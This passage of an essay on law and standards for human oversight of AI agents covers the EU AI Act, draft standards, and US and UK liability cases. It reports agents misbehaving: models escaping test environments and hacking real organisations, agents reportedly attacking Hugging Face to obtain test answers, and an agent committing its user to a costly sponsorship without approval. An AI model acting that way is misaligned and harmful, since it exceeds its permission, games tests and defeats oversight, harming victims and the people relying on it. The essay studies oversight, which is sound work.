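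That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Here, regulators and judges refused to let a weak practice define the rule. The authorities helped by publishing their interpretation of it three months before the GDPR applied, when companies had no established routine to defend. Even so, the appeal ruling against Uber came almost five years after the rule took effect.

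Another weakness of Article 22 is that it depends on whether a person took part in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who only watches a system, but can intervene effectively, may protect people better than someone who formally takes part in every decision but approves the results without scrutiny.

### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Nearly all assumed that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the experiments Green reviewed mostly suggested that they can't. People followed bad advice and overruled good advice, and explanations of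 the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help.

He also thought such policies did harm, because an agency could justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervised it, and then blame that official when it failed. He proposed that agencies be required to submit evidence that their form of oversight works, for public review, before they use the algorithm.

Most of the evidence concerned people who received a prediction or a risk score, so it does not prove that every way of supervising an agent will fail. But official opinion in Europe has moved towards Green's view. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists similar false assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its examples include a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When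 the suggestions were wrong, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate.

The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. It adds that it is not interpreting the law. If a court adopted that definition, a company would need evidence of what its reviewers had prevented.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the deployer and the "provider", which is usually the company that developed the system and put it on the market. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out.

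The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. The wording on automation bias is weak because a page of training material might satisfy it, and a reviewer who is aware of the problem can still approve a bad decision.

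Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Beyond that, they can organise their staff as they choose. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a maximum number of decisions per reviewer, a minimum time for each decision, or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

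The meaning of "effectively" in Article 14 is disputed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, and adds that "a regulator can verify it no better than a client can". On that reading, a company could comply even if its reviewer never overrode anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads the word as setting a stricter standard, since a rubber stamp is not effective oversight. The Act could have prevented this dispute by including a way to measure effectiveness.

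No court is likely to settle the question soon. The main duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them. Systems used in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and credit, now have until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, has until August 2028. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, so victims still have to rely on national negligence law and general product liability rules.

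### How a committee's text gains legal force

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission asked for standards on AI in 2023 and amended the request in 2025, with human oversight as one of ten subjects. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021, and its working groups write the drafts.

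A finished draft goes to a public enquiry. Each national body collects comments from anyone interested, then votes on the draft and sends its own comments to the committee. An earlier enquiry, on a quality management standard, gave countries 12 weeks, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. After the enquiry, the committee normally revises the text and the national bodies hold a formal vote before publication.

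A published standard gains legal effect under the Act only after the European Commission checks that it reflects the law and cites it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity then "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to public authorities. For example, if an agent that screens job applicants meets the cited standard, an authority that considers human oversight of the agent inadequate has to prove that the agent breaks Article 14.

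The European Parliament and national governments can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The standard is therefore almost, but not strictly, an upper limit on the oversight the law requires.

The presumption covers the provider's duties under Article 14, not the deployer's under Article 26. An employer that buys the screening agent cannot use the standard to prove that its recruiters have enough time to read applications. The standard can still affect the employer indirectly, because it includes a section on the provider's instructions, which the employer must follow.

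### The draft on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Until recently, oversight was covered in the same draft as logging and transparency, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still listed it there in April. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the separate draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells copies from €105.20, but the contents list is free.

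DIN's list shows that under the draft, the provider first identifies what could go wrong and how quickly someone would need to react, then chooses oversight measures and documents the choice. The measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. One subsection covers overloaded reviewers.

Approval before each action has no category of its own in the standard. It could fit under one of the others, and the section on biometric identification includes a similar measure, a technical block on results that nobody has reviewed. But the standard's structure suggests that the committee has not made the approval prompt the European model of oversight. This is some evidence that the first widespread practice does not automatically become the standard.

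When human reviewers intervene only after an alert, even skilled ones can't catch problems the system doesn't flag. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand control to a person in an unusual case, because it may not detect that the case is unusual. For example, an agent that confuses two customers with the same surname will probably not raise an alert.

Another subsection covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. This is realistic, since some systems act faster than anyone can respond, and pretending that people can intervene would produce the nominal supervision that air defence crews provide. But a provider can make intervention infeasible by choosing to build a faster agent, so the subsection's effect will depend on whether the provider must first consider slowing the agent down.

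The draft has separate subsections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, though the text of Article 14 mentions only awareness. Together they take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for biometric identification. Length is a crude measure, since one demanding test could matter more than several pages on documentation. But a provider could run an easy test with its own well-rested staff, and the result would reveal little about how a tired recruiter at another company would perform.

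CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry as of early December 2026. For now prEN 18229-3 is a draft, and following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

### Publishing first and answering comments later

The AI standards are badly late. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to finish them by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the JTC 21 committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also decided that they can skip the formal vote on a draft that receives a positive vote at the enquiry. If they do, the committee will address the comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication.

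The boards did not name the six drafts in their announcement. But the package covers the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, so the oversight standard may well be approved without a formal vote.

On 7 August, the day DIN published the draft, Anthropic announced that it would stop relying on approval prompts by default, after a test in which people stopped few dangerous commands. Anyone could have sent that evidence to a national standards body before the enquiry closed. But if the draft received enough votes, the committee could still publish it unchanged and leave the evidence for the second edition.

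By then, the first edition might be hard to replace. Companies preparing for December 2027 will have designed their products, written manuals and trained auditors around it. Some of their employees will probably sit on the committee that revises it, and they will have good reason to prefer small changes. The second edition will also need an enquiry and a Commission review before it can replace the first in the Official Journal. Forced password changes continued for similar reasons despite the evidence against them.

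The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties has weakened the case for rushing the standard. Those duties were still due in August 2026 when the boards adopted the fast track. The new deadline is almost 14 months after DIN's comment period ends. The committee could use some of that time to answer the comments, but companies also need time to prepare, and a standard published in November 2027 would come too late to help them much.

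The Commission's review could still stop a poor first edition. In reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission said it had rejected an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirements, because that standard defined "risk" differently and had a different aim. Accepting it would have been convenient for the companies that already used it. The Commission also reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and sent the committee a list of problems.

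But the Commission's criteria may not help with oversight. One is that a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. This makes sense for products like toasters, but the quality of oversight depends heavily on how many decisions each reviewer gets and how well the employer trains reviewers. Applied strictly, the criterion would favour rules about buttons and displays over rules about workload.

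### Who writes the standard

The Commission says academics, independent experts, public authorities and civil society groups make up more than half of JTC 21. Its source is a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says large technology companies dominate the committee. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the membership list omits employers and the questionnaire results are on a restricted platform. It is also unclear how many of the "independent" experts are consultants with clients in the industry.

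Four organisations receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting. The trade union confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all subjects, including AI. It leads the inclusiveness task group, but only national bodies can vote on the final text. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC (2026) seminar, the confederation complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. It does not have 34 experts to lobby 34 national bodies, and it described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have", with "limited teeth".

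Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that the rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including the companies that build AI systems and understand them best. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, even though a cited standard is. In an April 2026 letter, the Ombudsman pointed out that the Court of Justice had not yet decided whether the public interest might require disclosure of the drafts and minutes.

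Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful. But she suggested several ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, though it can decline these suggestions. She publicised them two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

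The Commission is right that a committee without industry experts would write a worse standard, but that doesn't justify concealing who employs them. When a compliance manager proposes that weekly log review is enough, others can judge the proposal better if they know that her company already reviews its logs weekly.

### Spain's interim guide

While they wait for the standard, companies can use national guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency published a non-binding guide to Article 14, dated 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The agency wrote it with participants in a government pilot scheme for AI systems, so early users helped shape official advice here too. The guide uses two invented examples, a system that awards public aid and one that controls an insulin pump.

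AESIA's guide includes a self-assessment questionnaire and proposes a "forced error" to keep reviewers alert, which seems to mean planting a mistake to see whether they notice. The guide still refers readers to the draft that used to contain the oversight rules, but AESIA has promised to update it as the standards develop. If companies build their procedures around the Spanish version before that update, they will have to decide whether the European one is worth switching to.

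### What a standard is good for

Without a common standard, every small provider would have to work out for itself what Article 14 means, and authorities in 27 countries might interpret it differently. Large companies can afford lawyers to deal with this, so a clear standard probably helps their smaller competitors more. It could also protect the public by ruling out the worst arrangements, such as a reviewer who can't stop the system.

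The burden of complying without the standard depends on what the system is used for. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it follows a standard. If it invents a better form of oversight, it only has to document its reasons and be ready to defend them to an authority. For biometric identification, however, a provider may assess its own system only if it follows the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do so.

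So a provider of recruitment software has more freedom than the shops that had to keep changing passwords under the payment card standard. It could lose much of that freedom if its customers insisted on a certificate of compliance with the European standard. The Commission can write its own specifications if the committee's work proves inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to cover the delay.

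### Checklists or planted errors

Many companies will check their oversight with a list of questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes one for Article 14, covering who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place, and whether the reviewers have adequate training. A company that cannot answer these questions has a problem, but a company could answer all of them satisfactorily without knowing whether its recruiters had ever caught a mistake.

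The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* shows how easily a product can pass this kind of check. It matches each of the five abilities in Article 14 to an existing feature of the coding agent or to one of the book's own procedures. For the ability to intervene, for example, it lists the escape key and the rewind command. This match is reasonable because a person can stop the agent with the escape key, but it doesn't show that she will notice when she should.

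A more direct method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the retailer with the refund agent adds 20 false edits to the 10,000 prompts its clerk sees in a month, with software to prevent them from taking effect, and the clerk refuses three. In the earlier example, his work was worth its cost only if he caught at least 48 per cent of errors. A clerk who met that standard would refuse three or fewer of the 20 less than one time in 400, so even this small test would show that the routine is failing. Distinguishing a clerk who catches 45 per cent of errors from one who catches 55 per cent would take many more planted errors.

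Companies can cheat on these tests by planting obvious mistakes or warning their staff. The test also has to count the legitimate edits a clerk blocks. Employees may dislike being secretly tested, and trade unions would want a say in how employers use the results. A high score does not guarantee less harm, as the Danish trial of pulse oximeters showed. Checklists are cheaper, and an inspector can use them to spot missing features without running an experiment.

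Even so, planted errors seem the better test of whether oversight is effective. They also fit one of the Commission's criteria, that tests in a standard should be reproducible and produce objectively verifiable results. They fit less easily with the other criterion, about products and resources. A provider can test its interface on volunteers, but the result will depend on workload and training, which the deployer controls. It would be sensible for providers to build the testing tool into the system and for deployers to run it on their own staff. Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to run such tests, though an authority could ask for the results as evidence that their reviewers are competent.

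*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* instead proposes making someone pay if oversight fails. A company that promises a large payment for failure has a reason to make its oversight work, even if nobody can inspect that oversight. The paper warns that courts refuse to enforce excessive penalties, which limits how well such a promise can prove that the oversight works.

### How well the rules fit agents

Most agents are outside these rules because the Act's high-risk categories depend on what a system is for. The categories cover an agent that ranks job applicants, even if it takes very few actions, but they do not normally cover a coding agent, however much freedom it has.

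Parts of Article 14 also suit a system that produces one result at a time better than an agent that takes a hundred steps. A recruiter can read a score and disregard it. If an agent has already emailed a rejection, she can apologize but cannot really reverse the output. The agent may also take ten more steps while she interprets the result of one.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposes that people should oversee what an agent is going to do as well as react to what it has done. The paper argues that this is compatible with Article 14, and that providers would have to design for it if reacting alone is not effective enough. Claude Code's Plan Mode is already a version of this. The three categories in the European draft seem to focus on watching and reacting, so it is unclear how much credit a provider would get for a good planning stage.

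A deployer that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose its developer did not intend can become the provider under the Act. For example, an employer that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants may have to show that people can oversee it effectively, as though the employer had built it. But the employer cannot redesign the agent, and the vendor can change how approval works with a software update.

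## Courts, agencies and insurers in the United States and Britain, 2025 to 2026

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general law like the AI Act, so a company there cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard on human oversight. Someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to rely on ordinary negligence or contract law, and officials have mostly issued voluntary guidance. Judges are therefore free to reject a weak practice, but they have few official rules to apply instead.

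### What 107 cases show about standards

The survey by Hurwitz and Lu is the best evidence that American courts will not simply adopt early practice. In cases about products such as cars, ladders and medical devices, judges usually let juries hear about industry standards but almost never treated compliance as a complete defense. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), for example, the court treated a national electrical code and the company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care. It gave more weight to a federal permit, because breaking a legally binding safety requirement can be negligent in itself.

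Pennsylvania's highest court deferred to ordinary usage in *Titus v. Bradford*, but in 2023 it confirmed that a manufacturer sued under strict liability for a defective design cannot tell the jury that the product met industry standards. The court reasoned that such evidence distracts from the product itself.

Judges also consider who wrote a standard and when. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, the court noted evidence that a standards committee might not have represented a broad range of interests. A claimant could raise the same objection to an oversight standard written mostly by companies that sell agents. In a Mississippi case, a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry had known in 1974. But courts sometimes let claimants use a later standard to show that a safer design was feasible. If the kitchen fire had happened in 2025, a 2027 standard might help the owner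 show that a technical block on recall records was possible, but not that the retailer should have known about it.

Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then read the results to find the relevant ones. ChatGPT wrote the first draft and also looked for patterns in their case summaries. They told the model that at least one of its citations was false and asked it to find an example. Some errors seem to remain. One footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, apparently a mixture of two cases that appear elsewhere in the article. The main finding is still credible because it matches the Restatement and the leading cases, but a lawyer should look up any case before relying on it.

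The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and too small for statistical analysis. It also contains only reported decisions, so it leaves out claimants who gave up or settled for little because the defendant had followed a standard. Under a rule that compliance is "not conclusive", juries could still find it persuasive nine times in ten. Edelman's random sample of employment cases is better evidence of how judges behave, and judges in those cases became more deferential to employers' procedures over time.

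Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will enter court mainly through expert witnesses. Jurors cannot easily judge how a company tested or monitored an agent, so an expert will use a standard to explain what competent work looks like. The two sides will then dispute whether the expert chose the right standard and applied it properly. Courts have excluded experts who listed standards without applying them, so the retailer's expert would need to explain why a document written for AI developers applies to a clerk who handles refunds.

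This gives early practice an indirect influence, since a standard that describes what companies already do can shape expert testimony even if no judge considers it binding. But the other side can also call an expert, and one who has measured how many errors the clerk catches should be more convincing than one who has only read a standard.

### NIST's agent initiative

NIST, whose password advice took years to correct, began work on agents early in 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), created in February, will help industry develop technical standards, support open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research on security and on how to identify agents. The resulting guidelines are to be voluntary.

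NIST's first requests for comment on AI agents covered their security, and their identity and authorisation. Reliable identification would help an investigator find out which agent changed a record and whose permission it had, but it would not show whether anyone had supervised the agent properly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation but not who is legally responsible for it.

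"Industry-led" standards are an obvious route for early practice to reach the law, since the companies with the most experience of agents also sell them. But NIST consults more widely. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a May event on how organisations handle AI incidents. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among future tasks.

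### Ten practices for agents that escape control

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that AI models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. In October three federal agencies responded with ten voluntary practices, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and "super intelligence" is the term federal agencies now prefer for advanced AI.)

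| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with those affected; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

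Practices 3, 4, 6 and 7 concern oversight most directly. The first two also prepare for it, since they include mechanisms to stop an agent quickly and drills for the staff who would respond. Practice 1 relies on technical limits, such as giving an agent access only to the systems it needs and restricting its connections to an approved list. It does not require a person to approve each action.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents", which probably does not include a retailer whose clerk approves every refund. They define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's policies or controls. This definition would also exclude the mistake with the heater. The refund agent confused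 two customers, but the clerk approved the edit, so the agent did not bypass any limit the retailer had set.

Much of the document restates familiar advice. The agencies cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework throughout, and several of the technical controls resemble changes OpenAI had already promised. In August, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

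The agencies do, however, advise against one important laboratory practice. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI to do this work. They also want outside auditors to assess the controls, and executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

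This is good evidence that agencies can use guidance to reject an early custom, and they did so within months of the incidents. But the document is not binding, and Painter's explanation raises a real difficulty. In Anthropic's August test, AI blocked many more dangerous commands than people did, so adding human reviewers may not improve monitoring. Technical limits and outside testing seem more promising ways to avoid depending on a single AI monitor.

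### The British statement on AI liability

Judges may well use the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement on AI liability, although it is not binding. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, and English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain, and negligence law to apply where no contract does. *AI liability*, a detailed summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a professional's duty to supervise AI output as putting a "human in the loop". A retailer could quote that phrase to defend its approval prompt, but the duty is to supervise the output, and an approval clicked in four seconds involves little supervision.

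The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to decide how much care was reasonable by considering industry guidance, expert evidence, how the defendant chose and tested the model, and common practice in the profession. Common practice can therefore influence the standard from the start. Its influence is stronger for doctors because, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes, the *Bolam* test still applies when they use AI.

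The law is less settled for agents that work with little human input. Pinsent Masons concludes from the statement that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for very autonomous systems without developing existing law. Both can be true, since a developer may be the most sensible party to sue even if current law does not quite make it liable. In the meantime, claimants will have good reason to sue the deployer, whose duty of care is easier to establish.

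### Required to use AI, then blamed for its mistakes

The taskforce also concluded that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. According to Legal Cheek (2026), the test is whether a reasonable practitioner of similar seniority and expertise would have used AI in those circumstances. One example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that a highly effective AI system could have detected. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains that the law already expects professionals to choose their tools with care, and that AI is one of those tools.

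Under *Bolam*, a radiologist who works without AI is not negligent for doing so if a responsible body of radiologists does the same and has a logical basis for it. As more hospitals adopt the system, fewer radiologists will work without it, and a court may eventually find that no responsible radiologist would. Early adopters therefore influence when everyone else has to use it. This requirement could save lives if the system is as good as the one in the example, but it would be harder to justify if hospitals bought the system because their competitors had, as happened with fetal monitors.

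If the radiologist wrongly overrules the system, the patient's lawyer may blame her for ignoring it, and if she accepts a wrong result, for not checking it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in a Harvard law journal's digest, describes the same predicament among social workers who use predictive software. He borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

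The radiologist's position is somewhat better in a civil claim. A wrong result does not prove negligence, and she should win if her decision was reasonable given what she knew. An NHS hospital trust may have to compensate a patient harmed by a faulty AI tool even if it took all reasonable care, though it could seek a contribution from the developer. That puts more of the cost on an institution that can choose a better tool or give its staff more time.

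But the law does not protect the doctor from a disciplinary hearing, and hindsight may make her decision look less reasonable than it was. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz separates transparency before deployment from interpretability afterwards to work out when clinicians may, must or must not rely on AI. The distinction is useful because a doctor may have good evidence that a system is accurate on average but be unable to tell whether it has misread a particular scan. If she cannot tell, a duty to check the result makes her responsible for harm she can do little to prevent.

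### Few decisions about supervision

Courts have given little direct guidance on how closely a company must supervise an AI agent. The best-known early decisions mostly concern who is responsible for what an AI system did. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That July, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. Neither decision sets out what adequate supervision would involve.

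*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) comes closer. Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then defended the citations when others questioned them. The judge penalised them for abandoning their role as gatekeepers. Checking a citation is easy and lawyers already had a professional duty to do it, so the case is of limited use for judging oversight of an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day. The *Benavides* verdict against Tesla is a better precedent for challenging the design of oversight, but it concerned a car and the jury gave no reasons.

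Settlements can end cases before appeal courts rule on them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's death, the family won an early ruling that let their main claims proceed. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could consider those claims. Hurwitz and Lu expect such settlements to make precedent develop more slowly, although a company may still change its practices to avoid another lawsuit.

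California's lawsuit against OpenAI may address supervision more directly. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The complaint alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, and that the company ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, and believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

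The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public. The complaint, quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes OpenAI's replies to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other material of little use. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had got round the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

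The claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the court may never have to define reasonable care as it would in a negligence case. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both, the total would be $400,000, though it might count misleading public statements separately. An order to change how OpenAI monitors its agents would matter far more than the penalty. To be enforceable, the order would probably have to specify what the company must do, since vague wording was the flaw in the FTC's order against LabMD.

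If OpenAI relies on industry practice, it can point to Painter's testimony that its competitors also use AI to monitor AI. The state can cite *The T.J. Hooper* in reply, or argue that repeated losses of control should have warned OpenAI that the usual method was not working. The state will find it harder to use the federal practices, because the agencies published them three months after the attack.

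### Laws that remove or add defences

California's AB 316 already prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). If the kitchen fire had happened in California, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had edited the record on its own. But AB 316 does not change the standard of care, so the owner would still have to prove that the retailer took too little care, and the retailer could still argue that one clerk and an approval prompt were normal.

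Texas has gone in the other direction in at least some cases. Htin describes its Responsible AI Governance Act as a safe harbour for developers that comply with NIST's risk management framework for AI or another nationally recognised one. The protection is limited to cases where the state's attorney general enforces the act, and an injured person who sues for negligence does so under different law. Like Ohio's defence for companies with good cybersecurity, it protects those who follow a framework, so its effect on oversight depends on what the framework requires.

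Some bills would prescribe a specific form of oversight. Htin cites a Californian proposal, SB 833, that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before an AI system acts in critical infrastructure. In a power station, such a rule might prevent a disaster if the operator had time to examine each action. But if badly drafted, it could also stop the operator from replacing approval prompts with a better safeguard.

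Federal bills would divide responsibility differently. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers published technical information. The professional would remain responsible for using the system properly, which would make the radiologist's predicament worse. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. That would give developers more reason to build systems that people can supervise.

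### What insurers can do

Insurers can require better oversight, charge lower premiums for it or refuse to cover the risk, and some have prepared to refuse. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that American insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. If the retailer's policy contained one, the insurer might not pay for the damage to the kitchen. The retailer would then have a stronger reason to prevent another fire, but if it could not afford the damages, the customer would go without compensation.

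In Britain, Clyde & Co advised insurers to consider how their policies deal with AI. If a policy does not mention AI, the insurer and the policyholder may find out whether it covers an agent's mistake only after an accident.

Htin hopes that insurers will improve the standard of care by pricing risk. He argues that a company will adopt a safety measure if its premium is higher than the cost of the measure, but the cost should be compared with the reduction in the premium. In the earlier example, a technical block cost the retailer $500 a month and prevented $1,500 of harm. The retailer would gain by buying the block if the insurer cut the premium by more than $500 a month. If the insurer gave no discount because it did not know whether the block worked, even a high premium would give the retailer no reason to buy it.

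Insurers may eventually know more than any single deployer because they see claims from many deployers. Harvard's insurer had that advantage when it examined accidents under anaesthesia. Claims data about agents will be less useful if most victims never discover what went wrong, as the owner of the heater might not have.

### A duty to make oversight possible

Under Htin's proposal, a person's mere presence would not satisfy the law. A deployer would be negligent if it put someone in charge of a high-risk AI system without designing the job around what people can do. In a 2016 experiment he cites, participants in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit even though it had already malfunctioned and a safe route was clearly marked. He would require deployers to train people for the system's failures and, in some jobs, to slow down their decisions. For example, a judge might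 have to write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score.

This would expose the weakness of the retailer's routine. The clerk spends 2,000 seconds a day on 500 prompts, or four seconds each. If software handled the harmless edits and sent him only the 20 that could affect someone's safety, he could spend 100 seconds on each. He could look up the return himself before seeing the agent's proposed edit, and would probably notice that the agent had chosen the wrong customer. A court could see that this arrangement was better without knowing how other retailers supervise their agents.

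Htin's legal argument is less convincing. He writes that the Carroll Towing formula breaks down when an AI system detects patterns no doctor can see, because the burden of checking the system approaches infinity. But the formula applies to each precaution separately. If human checking is impossible, a hospital can still test the system on past cases, limit its use or not use it at all, and the burden of each is finite.

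He also relies heavily on design frameworks, one of which consists of 36 questions. Like the checklists for Article 14, these frameworks would reveal less about whether reviewers can oversee an agent than planted errors would.

Htin also wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer followed an established standard. Following any widely recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. The presumption would help victims who cannot explain how a system failed, but the exception would give more power to the committees that write standards. If their standards described what most companies already did, custom would still determine what counts as reasonable care, which could undo some of the proposal's benefits.

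### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao aims his proposal mainly at developers and discusses the agent itself in more detail. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together, in which each person has to know what the other intends to do and adjust as things change. Yao thinks people treat AI agents as though they shared plans in this full sense, though he does not claim that they do. He also thinks harm often follows when an agent departs from what its user agreed to.

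One of his examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed without his approval to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

The Reasonable Agent Standard would require developers to build four safeguards into an agent. The agent would describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. When giving advice that people might rely on, it would show its sources and its uncertainty. During long tasks, it would check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goal. Whoever controlled the records would keep a log that nobody could secretly alter.

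Coding agents already ask for permission before some commands, but Yao points out that their prompts are designed around technical risks. He wants agents to stop and ask before actions that are irreversible, affect other people, or have serious financial or legal consequences. Under that rule, the Davos agent would have had to ask before agreeing to the sponsorship, and the refund agent before removing someone from a recall list. The refund agent could still have made ordinary edits without asking the clerk.

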